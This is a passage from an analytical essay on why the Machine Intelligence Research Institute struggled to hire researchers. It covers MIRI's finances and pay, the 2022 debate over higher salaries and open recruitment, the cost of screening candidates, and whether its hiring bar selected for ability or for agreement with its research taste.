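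A lack of money did not cause the slowdown. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, its highest forecast for the year, partly because of the cost of moving staff during the pandemic. It had received about $6.4 million from donors, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had just awarded it another $563,000. It put off its usual winter fundraiser until it had firmer plans to show donors. The last AIRCS workshops took place in early 2020, and in 2023 MIRI still had no plans for more.

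## Could MIRI have solved the shortage with higher pay and open recruitment?

### What MIRI earned, spent and kept

How much MIRI could pay depended on its finances, which changed a great deal over the decade. The table combines the tax filings in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* with MIRI's own counts of its research team. Amounts are in millions of dollars. "Reserves" means year-end net assets, including some MIRI couldn't spend, such as office improvements.

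| Year | Income | Spending | Reserves | Reserves in years of spending | Research staff at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 2014 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3 |
| 2015 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 6 |
| 2016 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 7 |
| 2017 | 5.9 | 2.1 | 7.6 | 3.6 | about 11 |
| 2018 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 8.9 | 2.4 | about 14 |
| 2019 | 4.8 | 6.1 | 8.6 | 1.4 | about 19 |
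| 2020 | 7.8 | 7.7 | 9.6 | 1.2 | – |
| 2021 | 25.6 | 6.8 | 29.6 | 4.4 | – |
| 2022 | 1.9 | 5.3 | 23.8 | 4.5 | – |
| 2023 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 19.7 | 2.9 | – |
| 2024 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 15.2 | 2.3 | – |

The staff figures for 2017 to 2019 are calculated backwards from the 20 researchers MIRI expected to have in February 2020. A dash marks a year without a comparable count. MIRI had about 30 staff of all kinds at the end of 2019. Intellispect's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, which also draws on the filings, gives 32 employees for 2022.

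Most of the jumps in MIRI's income came from a few large gifts. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, and in October 2017 it began a three-year grant that paid $1.25 million a year. Another donor gave $1.01 million in 2017. Open Philanthropy added to its support in 2019 and recommended a further $7.7 million in 2020. MIRI's 2021 reserves came largely from large cryptocurrency donations.

### When money could have limited hiring

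In 2014 MIRI had more than two years' spending in reserve, which fits Soares's recollection that MIRI sent donors elsewhere. The next year it set out to grow. MIRI's *Targets 1 and 2* (2015) told donors that $250,000 would pay for one to three more researchers, bringing the total to six to eight. With $500,000, MIRI (2015) expected to expand to about ten core researchers and perhaps also hire one or two type theorists. On the last day of the drive, MIRI's *Final fundraiser day* (2015) put the total raised at $543,373. MIRI therefore had the money it had asked for, but it ended 2015 with six researchers and 2016 with seven.

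Money was a more serious limit in 2016. When that year's fundraising drive fell short, *MIRI's November 2016 Newsletter* (2016) said that MIRI could try out a number of possible hires, but only if it felt confident about funding over the next few years. MIRI then hoped to grow to 13–17 research staff and spend $3–4 million a year. At that rate, its $3.1 million in reserves would have lasted nine to twelve months, though they look comfortable for a team of seven.

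This changed within a year. The 2017 fundraiser brought in $2.5 million, twice its highest target, and MIRI (2017) suggested that its regular supporters might consider giving to other projects. In 2018 MIRI spent as much as it had planned to spend in 2019. According to MIRI (2018), the unexpected money went on workshops, internships, better offices, competitive pay for senior recruits, and raises for staff who had earlier asked for low salaries to save MIRI money. The research team grew by three. Hiring was behind plan despite the extra spending, so a lack of money can't have been what held it back.

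Funding again affected MIRI's hiring plans in 2019 and 2020, though less than in 2016. Faster hiring had brought reserves down to a little over a year's spending, and MIRI wanted 1.25 to 1.5 years' worth before it committed to more salaries (MIRI 2019). A bad year for donations would have slowed its planned growth.

From 2021, money did not limit MIRI's hiring. If MIRI had hired ten more researchers that year at a cost of $300,000 each, its reserves would still have covered three years with no new income. Instead, it spent less in 2022. MIRI later explained that it had scaled back its ambitions for alignment research while it rethought its strategy in 2021 and 2022.

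Soares argued in 2015 that money could widen the pool of candidates. In 2017, MIRI told donors that with about ten times as much funding, it would offer well-paid trial periods and look for recruits in more places. Its income in 2021 was eleven times that of 2016, but by then it had given up the research that most of those recruits were meant for. MIRI had both the money and a plan for using it only from about 2018 to 2020, when it focused its recruiting mostly on engineers.

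### What MIRI paid

The filings list the pay of directors, officers and the best-paid employees, so an ordinary researcher probably earned less than the figures suggest. Soares earned $66,250 in 2015 and $70,000 in each of the next two years. Yudkowsky's pay rose from $103,120 in 2014 to $125,000 in 2017. In 2019 Fallenstein earned $144,000 and Tarleton $128,333.

A former MIRI recruiter recalled that in 2016, new employees told MIRI how much they needed to not worry about money, and MIRI decided whether to pay it. The recruiter gave two figures, one that would have left about $1,000 a month after expenses and one three times as high, which matched their earlier salary as a data scientist in Texas. MIRI preferred the lower figure. When MIRI began hiring engineers around 2018, it offered them $100,000 to $200,000, which the recruiter guessed was about 60% of what they could have earned at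 a company like Facebook.

A young mathematician choosing between MIRI and a postdoc, as Garrabrant was in 2015, gave up little or no income by joining MIRI, while a good programmer gave up perhaps $100,000 a year. If low pay was a large part of the problem, it should mainly have deterred engineers, and mathematicians whom technology companies or hedge funds wanted to hire.

MIRI sometimes paid very well. In 2017 it said it was generally happy to give excellent applicants "whatever salary they would need to work at MIRI". Kmett, the famous Haskell developer, earned $428,513 in 2019, more than three times as much as Soares, who ran the organisation. By 2021 Kmett's pay was $599,902. MIRI had evidently set aside Muehlhauser's worry about unequal pay by 2019, at least for Kmett. No agent foundations researcher in the filings for those years earned nearly as much as Kmett.

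### The 2022 argument

In 2022 readers of the blog *Astral Codex Ten* argued about why MIRI didn't simply pay people more, and *Have You Tried Hiring People?* brought their comments to LessWrong. Like Naik in 2014, the critics reasoned that an employer with money but too few applicants should raise its offer until enough good people apply.

Critics also thought MIRI made applying needlessly hard. Its page for research fellows asked people to attend at least one research workshop before applying, and recommended going to several meetings of a local MIRIx group and publishing new ideas on a forum. One critic pointed out that MIRI was competing for people who could easily get jobs worth $500,000 a year at a large technology company. Another spent ten minutes looking for the next workshop and found only a list of old ones, the latest from 2018. This critic also worried that applicants might have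 to pay their own way. MIRI had in fact paid for everything, including flights, but applicants were unlikely to know that if the job page didn't make it clear.

A software engineer had published work on a problem MIRI said it cared about. The engineer reported waiting months for an answer and then getting one dismissive sentence, while an ordinary company took less than a month to go from application to job. Viktoriya had a similar experience with MIRI in 2020. Neither account includes MIRI's side, but both people had already done the kind of work MIRI said it wanted to see and got little response.

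Daniel Kokotajlo defended MIRI, although he called its difficulty in hiring a mystery. He argued that money easily buys results that somebody can measure, but that when results are hard to judge, a senior person has to read each report, check its facts and listen to the case for why it matters.

He also doubted that money motivates many people to do this work. If it did, he asked, why had nobody who thought AI risk was science fiction turned up with a useful new proof about logical inductors and asked for a job? One reader answered that he had never heard of any well-paid research posts at MIRI before. Another wrote that he might have signed up if he had known that anyone was offering six figures. These replies seriously weaken Kokotajlo's evidence, because people can't respond to a salary they haven't heard of. MIRI had offered to pay whatever an excellent applicant needed, but it said so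 on a page for donors.

### What it costs to judge a candidate

Kokotajlo's point about judging research is stronger, and invented numbers help to test it. If a senior researcher needs 20 hours to judge each candidate, and one candidate in 50 is good enough and takes the job, then each hire requires 1,000 hours of judging, about half a researcher's working year.

That is a lot of staff time, but it isn't a good reason to stop looking. If the new researcher does about as much as the person who judged them and stays for four years, MIRI gains four years of work for half a year spent. It would only break even if about one candidate in 400 succeeded, when each hire would take 8,000 hours of staff time. Newcomers also need time from their colleagues, so the break-even success rate would be somewhat higher.

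MIRI's real results with engineers may have been much worse than in the invented case. The former recruiter made a rough guess from memory that recruiting had taken about one year of Shlegeris's time and that the people MIRI hired had done work equivalent to about one year of his time. The return might have been better if the engineering projects had lasted longer.

The effect of higher pay depends on whom it attracts. If it attracts more candidates of the same quality, each hire still takes 1,000 hours. MIRI can hire more researchers, but its existing ones do less research in the meantime. If it mostly attracts people who want the salary and only one candidate in 100 succeeds, the time per hire doubles to 2,000 hours.

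Higher pay could also persuade good candidates to accept. Suppose one candidate in 25 is good enough, but half of those turn MIRI down for a better-paid job, which gives the original hiring rate of one in 50. If a higher offer persuaded all of them to accept, evaluation time would fall to 500 hours per hire. Losing a good candidate after an offer is especially wasteful because researchers have already spent the time evaluating them. MIRI could raise its offers at that stage without advertising a high salary, but a private offer wouldn't attract people who never apply because they assume the pay is bad.

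A first screen by a test or an assistant can save even more of the senior researcher's time. Suppose it cuts 50 candidates to 10 without using any of that time, and keeps 80% of the good ones. Judging the remaining 10 takes 200 hours and produces 0.8 of a hire on average, so each hire takes 250 hours. Because the screen rejects some good people, MIRI would need about 63 applicants for each hire instead of 50. If the screen lost half of the good candidates, each hire would take 400 hours and 100 applicants. The screen saves time as long as it does better than chance.

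Pay and screening therefore work well together. Better pay and open advertising bring in applicants, and screening keeps most of them from taking up researchers' time. The critics were asking for better pay and open advertising, and Kokotajlo's objection was mostly about what would happen without screening.

### Who pays for the screen

MIRI had an easy way to test programmers, the multiple-choice quiz that Viktoriya took. A similar test for agent foundations is much harder to write, because the job is to find a precise question where there isn't one yet. MIRI instead used the steps the critics disliked to see how somebody worked on an unsolved problem.

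But this screen saves MIRI's time by using the applicant's. It is least attractive to people with good alternatives, including many of those MIRI wanted. One reader compared it with a computer science degree, which takes years but is useful to hundreds of employers. A record of posts about MIRI's problems was useful to very few. The reader exaggerated a little in saying that only MIRI would care, since other alignment groups were hiring by 2022, but none of those groups formally required applicants to work their way up through the forum.

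MIRI could have paid candidates for the trial. In the hypothetical case, paying the 10 remaining candidates $5,000 each for two weeks' work would cost $50,000, or about $62,500 per eventual hire. That is roughly a tenth of Kmett's 2021 pay. MIRI paid some engineering applicants and research associates, but it usually already knew the associates well.

A first reader doesn't have to be a senior researcher, but does need to know the subject. The former recruiter once found a promising email from Tanya Singh in MIRI's pile of uncertain applications. Singh had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and wanted to help. A colleague didn't see why the recruiter was so excited, but passed on a contact at the Future of Humanity Institute, where Singh ended up working. The recruiter had also heard that MIRI gained a good deal in its early days from having somebody else read Yudkowsky's email. This worked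 because the reader knew the field and could recognise a valuable message.

### People who come for the money

The recruiter gave a different main reason for MIRI's half-hearted recruiting. MIRI had few managers, so it wanted people who would work out for themselves how to reduce the risk from AI. Somebody who joined because the job paid $1 million a year might instead work out how to get more money from donors. The recruiter wrote that another organisation might know how to make good use of people who care mainly about their pay, but MIRI did not.

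This is a reasonable worry about work that is secret, loosely supervised and hard to judge, but it applies much less to someone who already cares about AI risk and has a mortgage. In one failed search, for example, MIRI wanted to pay somebody to become an expert on machine learning for the benefit of the rest of the staff. The training would also have qualified that person for a very well-paid job elsewhere, so interviewers had to guess who would stay. MIRI tried out more than one candidate and hired nobody. A salary closer to the outside offers would have made it easier to keep whoever it trained.

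Kokotajlo also guessed, without data, that the best researchers are about 100 times as productive as people at the 95th percentile, "or something like that". If he was even roughly right, MIRI had good reason to reject most applicants, and equally good reason to pay well and search widely. Searching narrowly or losing anyone over salary would have been a serious mistake, because missing one of the best researchers would do more harm than years of wasted interviews.

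### Paying famous mathematicians

Critics often proposed hiring Terence Tao of UCLA, one of the most celebrated living mathematicians. Suggested offers ranged from $500,000 a year for six months' work to $10 million. Kokotajlo replied that people had proposed this many times before. In June 2022 a LessWrong user called P. asked whether anyone had tried it.

Yudkowsky had already said that MIRI would certainly pay Tao if Tao wanted to work on the problem. But whenever Yudkowsky asked about making an offer, his advisers told him that nobody can pay mathematicians of that level to work on things that don't interest them. He said MIRI had "extensively verified" that this didn't work well with university professors. His comment gives no names, sums or number of attempts, so it is evidence that MIRI approached some professors, but not of how good the offers were.

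Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said on a podcast in 2022 that he had talked to Tao about the subject. He imagined bringing the world's best scientists together once AI came close to human level, but admitted that he hadn't told Tao the full plan. He didn't mention offering Tao a job.

P. drafted an email to Tao and asked for comments. Readers thought the email would put him off because it said that important people considered the problem urgent but gave him no technical question to think about. P. then learned that someone with a better chance of success would contact Tao soon, and left it to them. Another reader later asked for news, but nobody reported a result.

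Someone at MIRI gave a better reason to expect mathematicians to refuse, which was that AI safety had few well-defined mathematical questions for them to work on. Money might draw their attention to the field, but probably wouldn't be enough to make them change their research. Yudkowsky had made much the same complaint in 2013.

Some leading academics do change jobs for money. A commenter on P.'s post cited Abhinav Kumar, who helped solve the famous sphere-packing problem in 24 dimensions and left a post at MIT for a hedge fund. But a hedge fund can soon tell whether an idea makes money, and Kumar may have had other reasons to leave. Another commenter said that people had offered top academics more than $500,000 a year to work on alignment, on a small scale and mostly in computer science. Many had refused, and some had been offended, seeing the offer almost as a bribe.

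Scott Aaronson, a leading theoretical computer scientist, is a more encouraging case. According to a reader, he had written on his blog that he would consider working on alignment for a year for $500,000. In June 2022 he announced that he would spend a year working on alignment at OpenAI. He already knew the arguments about AI risk and many of the people involved, and had taught Paul Christiano, one of the field's best-known researchers. His case suggests that MIRI should have started with eminent people who were already curious, but it doesn't show that money could win over someone who found the subject dull.

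Some of the proposals assumed that MIRI was far richer than it was. One commenter was "pretty sure" it had about ten billion dollars, but its reserves at the end of 2021 were under $30 million. Paying Tao $10 million would have used a third of them. Another reader had heard of a plan to pay 100 top researchers $1 million each for a year, which would have cost more than three times MIRI's reserves. But MIRI could have afforded the $500,000 offer, which was less than it paid Kmett that year.

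### Prizes and professional recruiters

One critic wanted prizes of $10 million for any research that Yudkowsky or Christiano thought had made real progress. A prize lets people anywhere try without a visa or an interview, and the organiser pays only for success. But someone still has to read the entries, and a large prize attracts many bad ones. Another critic suggested reading a random sample of the work and paying people according to its quality. This would save time, but a sample can easily miss the one excellent entry, which matters a lot if the best work is far better than the rest.

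Christiano's Alignment Research Center offered a smaller prize in 2022 for proposals on a problem it had posed. MIRI had announced a bounty in late 2021 for written game sessions that recorded the game master's thoughts at each step, to be used as training data for AI. A buyer can specify that kind of product in advance, so the bounty didn't test whether a large prize would bring in new ideas about agent foundations.

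There is even less evidence on professional recruiters. Kokotajlo had been told that Open Philanthropy once tried something like recruiting through LinkedIn and that it failed. He guessed that MIRI had tried similar things, but said he didn't know. He also vaguely remembered that either Open Philanthropy or MIRI had paid eminent academics to engage with the subject. His account is weak evidence because it includes no dates, salaries or candidate numbers. Three employees did most of MIRI's own recruiting, some of them alongside other jobs, and the former recruiter admitted that none of the team was a great recruiter.

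A search firm might well have struggled to find suitable researchers. *Be careful with outsourcing hiring*, which describes one hiring process at another organisation, warns that employers who know little about hiring can't tell whether the firm they pay is doing it well. MIRI knew a lot about its research, but a recruiter would have needed a description of the skills to look for, and Yudkowsky had found those skills hard to describe.

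The obstacle was smaller for a narrower job, such as the 2016 type theorist position. One critic estimated that a specialist search would cost $50,000 to $100,000 per hire, less than 2% of what MIRI spent in 2022. MIRI could have tried such a search for one position and compared the candidates with those from its workshops. Yudkowsky commented on the LessWrong discussion. After MIRI turned to policy and public communication, a reader checked its hiring page and found it in about the same state.

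## Did the hiring bar measure ability or agreement with MIRI's research taste?

MIRI's leaders could not write down the skills they wanted, so they relied on recognising suitable researchers when they met them. Critics suspected that this mostly selected people who agreed with the leaders.

### The case that "few are suited" means "few agree"

A few people at MIRI decided which problems in agent foundations mattered, whether an answer counted as progress and who was good enough to join. Almost no other institutions worked in the field, so their judgment had little outside check. By contrast, a mathematics department hiring a number theorist asks number theorists elsewhere for letters, and journals it doesn't control have already checked the candidate's papers. If the department has odd tastes, other departments will hire the good people it turns down.

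Suppose those few people were wrong about the problems. An able researcher who noticed would propose different work, and MIRI would conclude that this researcher lacked judgement, while someone who shared the mistake would look talented. MIRI would then find hardly anyone suitable, however many able people there were, and its new staff would be unlikely to point out the error. This could happen even if MIRI acted in good faith and everyone it hired was brilliant, so its difficulty in hiring would be weak evidence about how many others could do the work.

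MIRI's own writing partly supports the claim that the bar measured agreement. In MIRI's review of its 2013 research, Muehlhauser said that what counted as Friendly AI research was a matter of debate, and for most of the review he used the term to mean what Yudkowsky thought of as Friendly AI research. This definition was practical because Yudkowsky had posed most of the problems, but it also meant that a candidate's work counted only if Yudkowsky thought it did.

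In 2018 Nate Soares admitted that MIRI had required an "extremely close fit" on research taste, and that even after relaxing this it wanted people who were "fairly close". So MIRI itself described taste as a requirement. The dispute is over how many good researchers this requirement excluded, and whether MIRI had a sound reason to exclude them.

### Why an employer might insist on taste

Soares's reason for relaxing the requirement is also a good defence of having had it. He wrote that the new engineering research seemed to "give out its own guideposts" more than agent foundations did. In agent foundations, a researcher can spend a year proving theorems that clear up nothing, because a proof doesn't show whether the theorem was worth proving. With so little feedback, researchers have to rely on their own sense of what matters, so an employer has good reason to examine it.

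Soares gave an example of this kind of judgement in 2017, in a reply to Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety. Dewey's *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017) assesses the core of the agent foundations agenda. Soares wrote that MIRI's problems rarely corresponded to particular accidents. MIRI studied logical uncertainty, he said, because any system that reasons about the physical world must cope with it, and because understanding such reasoning should help prevent many kinds of failure.

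He compared the mistakes he feared to a choice the designers of the C programming language made in the early 1970s. They marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and programs still have security holes as a result. At the time, no record of break-ins showed that the choice deserved study, so a person would have needed a feel for which small decisions were dangerous.

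Another defence is Muehlhauser's point about motivation, that people who treat MIRI's problems as ordinary mathematics drift towards questions of no use to it. This could happen with FairBot, the program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. A logician who wants to publish in a logic journal might study how FairBot behaves under ever stronger axioms. Somebody worried about real AI systems would ask what happens when the program has to stop searching for a proof, which is the case Critch worked out. Both would prove sound theorems, but Critch's was much more useful to MIRI.

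Yet Muehlhauser was measuring value by MIRI's standard, so his observation doesn't show whether the other mathematicians missed the point or had a different view of it. His 2013 review also gives reasons to look more widely, since he thought that a broad community could do much of the research and that many of the problems made sense without mentioning AI. He had found earlier related work for every problem Yudkowsky had described. Anatol Rapoport had written about cooperation between similar players in 1966, and Jürgen Schmidhuber had studied programs that improve themselves. Muehlhauser did not think any of this work had produced good solutions. But these researchers had come close to MIRI's questions without MIRI's help, so noticing such questions can't require a very rare mind.

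The argument from motivation also justifies less than MIRI asked for. It supports hiring people who care about AI risk, but not requiring them to agree closely with MIRI about research. Steinhardt cared about AI risk in 2013 and still preferred to study how an AI could learn what people value, so he would have met the first requirement but not the second.

The small size of the team is a better reason for requiring agreement. Three researchers with three different agendas can't check each other's work or build on it. A newcomer who rejected the agenda in 2014 would have worked more or less alone, and nobody at MIRI would have been well placed to judge the work. This problem shrinks as a team grows, and by the end of 2019 MIRI had about 19 research staff.

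### How separate requirements create scarcity

A calculation with invented numbers shows how an employer can find almost nobody to hire even when there are plenty of able people. It starts with 20,000 mathematicians and applies MIRI's requirements one at a time.

| Requirement | Share who meet it | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical ability | 5% | 1,000 |
| Interest in formalising philosophy | 10% | 100 |
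| Concern about AI risk | 10% | 10 |
| Willingness to move to Berkeley | 30% | 3 |
| Shared research taste | 20% | 0.6 |

An average of 0.6 suitable people means there is about a 55% chance that none exists. Without the requirement of shared taste, the average is three and that chance falls to about 5%, even though the number of people with the ability is 1,000 in both cases.

The order of the requirements doesn't affect the result, so it would be wrong to blame taste alone. Letting people work from anywhere would alone raise the average from 0.6 to 2. Dropping only the requirement of shared taste would raise it to 3, and dropping only the requirement of concern about AI risk would raise it to 6. MIRI could also change some of the percentages. If talks and seminars persuaded 20% of the people at the third step instead of 10%, every later figure would double. Persuading them would take much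 less time than training more mathematicians.

The calculation assumes that the traits are independent, so that somebody who enjoys formalising philosophy is no more likely than other mathematicians to worry about AI. But people who enjoy abstract arguments may well take the arguments about AI more seriously. Suppose 30 of the 100 people at that stage are concerned, instead of 10. Nine of them would move to Berkeley. Suppose also that many of them came to the subject through Yudkowsky's essays, so that half share MIRI's taste. That leaves 4.5 people, more than seven times as many as before, from the same number of able mathematicians. MIRI hired at least twelve researchers between 2014 and 2017, which suggests that the traits tend to be correlated.

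They can also work against each other, because the most able mathematicians are more likely to have permanent posts they don't want to leave. If only 10% of the concerned group would move, the original calculation gives 0.2 people.

When traits are correlated, it is harder to tell how much people are being selected for taste. In the example with 4.5 people, MIRI rejects only half of the final candidates for their taste, but that share excludes any mathematicians who disliked Yudkowsky's essays, stopped reading before they became concerned about AI, and so never applied. Others may rule themselves out because they think they know too little mathematics. One alignment researcher outside MIRI described mentoring three people who cared about the problem and could think well about it, but who believed they needed very advanced mathematics to contribute.

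The way MIRI communicated may also have reduced the pool of researchers. Open Philanthropy believed in 2016 that MIRI's undiplomatic style had made some mainstream AI researchers reluctant to work on AI risks at all, because they feared being associated with the organization.

### What outside reviewers thought of the new hires

If MIRI's bar had selected for very rare ability, competent outsiders should have been impressed by the people who passed it, even if they disliked the problems those people worked on. Open Philanthropy's 2016 review came close to testing this. MIRI sent it five results from the previous 18 months that MIRI considered particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour results from newer staff, partly to judge what one more hire would contribute.

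Four technical advisers (Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei and Christopher Olah) reviewed the written work, as did seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and why it mattered for safety. The advisers and Open Philanthropy's staff then met for a day to compare their impressions.

The advisers found most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". They thought the five results together were about what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The clear exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on computer-checked proofs, which its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. Another paper got very mixed reviews.

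These judgements suggest that MIRI's newer researchers were able, but not that their ability was extremely rare, since universities have many intelligent graduate students. The exception concerns Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, which appeared at a conference on theorem proving, a field with its own standards of difficulty. A specialist could see that the paper was hard without accepting MIRI's view of why it mattered. Even for this paper, Open Philanthropy struggled to find somebody qualified and settled for one outside reviewer.

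The comparison with a graduate student has limits. The five results were only a selection of the team's work, and the same researchers were also running workshops and recruiting. The advisers also stressed that a student with a supervisor would have produced substantially more, though Soares did not think supervision was a key bottleneck. If the advisers were right, the modest output was partly due to how MIRI organised its research. Some people just below the bar might have done as well with a good supervisor as MIRI's hires did without one.

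The review directly affected hiring. Open Philanthropy, MIRI's largest potential donor, had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more full-time researchers. It gave $500,000 for one year instead, mainly because its own research taste led it to doubt MIRI's research.

### The papers that led to logical induction

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much longer conversations than they had time for, whether or not it had made real progress. The forecast was good, but it doesn't help us decide whether the work was good, because MIRI expected the same reaction either way.

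Soares gave a further explanation in 2018, saying that an answer usually sounds obvious once somebody has cleared up the confusion, and that he knew of no venue in AI where researchers could report simply having become less confused. He apologised for how poorly his own papers explained what had puzzled him. A reviewer could easily underrate good work of this kind, but would also have trouble telling it apart from bad work.

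MIRI had stronger evidence in logical induction, its method for assigning probabilities to unproved statements. The reviewers had judged two of the papers, "Inductive coherence" and "Asymptotic convergence in online learning with unbounded delays", to be unimportant and their directions unpromising. MIRI (2016) pointed out in its reply that both had led directly to logical induction. Logical induction was the fifth result MIRI had sent, but MIRI had not yet written it up, so the academics never saw it. Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, after an in-person presentation.

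The following year, Open Philanthropy (2017) received a very positive review of the new result from a machine learning researcher outside MIRI who was interested in AI safety and generally regarded as outstanding in the field. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody comparable who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. Largely because of this review, it renewed and increased its support sooner than it had expected.

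This review is the best outside evidence that MIRI's selection worked. "Logical Induction" had five authors, all of whom were on MIRI's staff or soon would be. MIRI's researchers had also been right, and the reviewers wrong, about whether the two earlier papers would lead anywhere. But this is one anonymous review of one result, and a theorem can be excellent mathematics and still do little to make AI safe. Most of Open Philanthropy's advisers remained sceptical that the research would be of value.

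Open Philanthropy wrote much less about the research when it explained its 2019 and 2020 grants. Its 2019 grant page says that it saw the pros and cons much as before and that it set the amount by combining the judgements of a committee. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020) gives the same explanation for that year's grant. About $1.46 million of the 2020 grant came through a new partnership with Ben Delo, a founder of a cryptocurrency trading platform, according to MIRI (2020). By then MIRI was keeping most of its new results private, so outsiders had little to review.

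### Able people who disagreed

Dewey's 2017 assessment is mostly about whether MIRI had chosen the right problems. He agreed that existing theories of reasoning and decision were unsatisfying, and that designers who don't understand what an AI system is doing should be very worried. But he doubted that the first advanced systems would resemble MIRI's formal descriptions. He gave the research about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if it reached maturity while little other alignment work took place. He cut this to about 10% because other approaches looked more promising, especially training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve.

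Part of Dewey's doubt came from how few AI researchers had become strong advocates of the work. He expected a reasonable number of them to recognise good basic science even if its style was unfamiliar. MIRI's reputation might have put them off, but Dewey pointed out that other topics MIRI had proposed were attracting much more interest. Researchers at Berkeley, for example, were publishing on how to specify human values and how to build systems that accept correction.

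Dewey also gave a counterexample, MIRI's decision theory. After talking with a very small number of philosophers who had studied it seriously, he was fairly sure that it was a very significant step forward. Few professional philosophers had taken it up, which he attributed to social dynamics and poor communication. He thought it less likely that outsiders had overlooked good work in the rest of the agenda, because he knew of no similar group of informed outsiders who admired it.

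Informed and sympathetic people disagreed with MIRI about what to work on. Dewey had a background in alignment research and had worked with MIRI before. Somebody at MIRI later said they were surprised by how far apart their views were, and by how much of the reasoning behind the agenda was not obvious to good researchers. Dewey was capable and concerned about AI, but after 100 hours of study he still did not share MIRI's research taste. A hiring bar that required an extremely close match with that taste would have excluded him and probably most of the advisers, however talented they were.

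The reviewers also had their own research tastes. Wei Dai, an independent researcher whose ideas had influenced MIRI's decision theory, commented under Dewey's post that all four advisers either had a background in machine learning or favoured approaches based on it. Two of them worked at OpenAI, and he noted that Open Philanthropy did not seem to have consulted similarly critical advisers before giving OpenAI a grant. Another commenter replied that nobody outside MIRI knew its work better than Christiano, who had started with MIRI's approach and moved towards machine learning.

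Wei Dai then named eight other people who knew the work from MIRI's research forum. They would not all have been neutral judges, because Vadim Kosoy had written one of the papers under review and MIRI had hired Demski, Benson-Tilsen and Eisenstat since the grant. This research takes so long to understand that few people learn it unless they like it, and MIRI naturally wanted to hire those who did. Christiano had thought about the subject for longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that his optimism might reflect a deeper understanding.

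In 2022, Rice and Manheim's *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* still described this approach as one of the most controversial and ambitious in AI safety. The sceptics look better on one point now than they did in 2016, because AI has since advanced mainly through deep learning. The advisers had strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

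### A former researcher's account

In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), Jessica Taylor describes working at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, after taking a pay cut to go there instead of to Google. She had reached several of Yudkowsky's ideas on her own before reading his essays, including the view that probability theory and computation together can describe ideal learning. An able person can therefore come to share much of MIRI's outlook without being taught it. She enjoyed the company of thoughtful people at MIRI and did some of her best research there, including her part in logical induction.

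Her view of how MIRI chose people is much less flattering. She wrote that everything she knew about getting hired pointed towards having "little mental resistance to organizational narratives". She thought MIRI probably wouldn't have hired her if she had trusted her own judgement over the organisation's. This is a more serious charge than selecting for research taste, because people who defer to their employer are less likely to notice when its research is going wrong.

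Taylor also recalled people at MIRI saying they could make faster progress than others because they were "actually trying" and others weren't. An employer who believes this will give little weight to what a candidate has achieved elsewhere, since it doesn't show whether the candidate was "actually trying". Taylor worried that a group's belief that it is unusual can make its members insular and stop them learning from outsiders. She did not object to the belief itself, and gave the early quantum physicists as an example of a small group that had a large effect on history.

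Taylor's account calls for caution because it gives the impression of someone MIRI hired, and she names nobody MIRI rejected for disagreeing. Most of it concerns the harm she believed the surrounding community had done. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, disputed much of that in a reply and attributed many of the problems to a group hostile to MIRI, but his objections did not concern hiring. Taylor disagreed with MIRI's leaders about how soon human-level AI would arrive, so MIRI did employ people who disagreed on important questions. Soares's 2016 description of the ideal researcher suggests that MIRI wanted independent thinkers whose ideas its own researchers found promising.

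### How to tell ability from agreement

MIRI could have tested its bar with a blind assessment of candidates' work. For example, it could have asked 40 applicants, including some it meant to reject, to spend two weeks on the same vague problem. It could then have sent the results, without names, to its own researchers, to logicians elsewhere and to alignment researchers with other approaches. Each judge would score skill and the promise of the direction separately, to keep judgments of ability apart from research taste.

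If suitable people were scarce, hardly any applicants would be rated highly for skill by any of the judges. If MIRI was selecting for taste, the outside judges would rate many of the applicants MIRI meant to reject as skilled, and MIRI's judges would mark those applicants down mainly for their research direction. The test wouldn't be perfectly blind, since people who have read Yudkowsky's essays tend to use the essays' vocabulary.

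Agreement among MIRI's own researchers would prove little, because MIRI had chosen them for similar taste, so agreement with outsiders would be better evidence. Suppose MIRI's judges and the outside judges each picked the best five of the 40 applicants. By chance alone, the two lists would share fewer than one name on average. If they shared four, MIRI's bar would be measuring something that people with other tastes could also see, but if they shared only one, it would mostly be measuring MIRI's own view. That view might still be the better one, as it was about the papers that led to logical induction, so we would also need to see what the applicants did later.

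MIRI could also have followed the later work of the workshop applicants it rejected in 2013, but a simple comparison with the people it hired would be biased in MIRI's favor. Those it hired got a salary, colleagues and years to work on the problems, while most of the others presumably had to earn a living doing something else. A fairer comparison would be between people who only just passed and people who only just failed, especially those who found another way to do alignment research. If the two groups did equally good work, MIRI was turning away people it should have hired. But with only about a dozen hires in four years, one exceptional person could change the result.

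Someone would still have to judge the later work. Problems that MIRI had stated precisely in advance would help, because whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on who finds it. Soares reported in 2018 that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of one such problem, which concerned how an agent can trust its successors. Rejected applicants could have tried the same problem, and solving it would have shown that they had the ability, but not whether MIRI was right to choose it.

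There is no public record of MIRI making any of these comparisons. MIRI's own researchers judged the participants at its workshops and knew who they were. An outside panel would have been easiest to arrange before 2018, when MIRI still published most of its research.

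## Have suitable researchers turned up outside MIRI?

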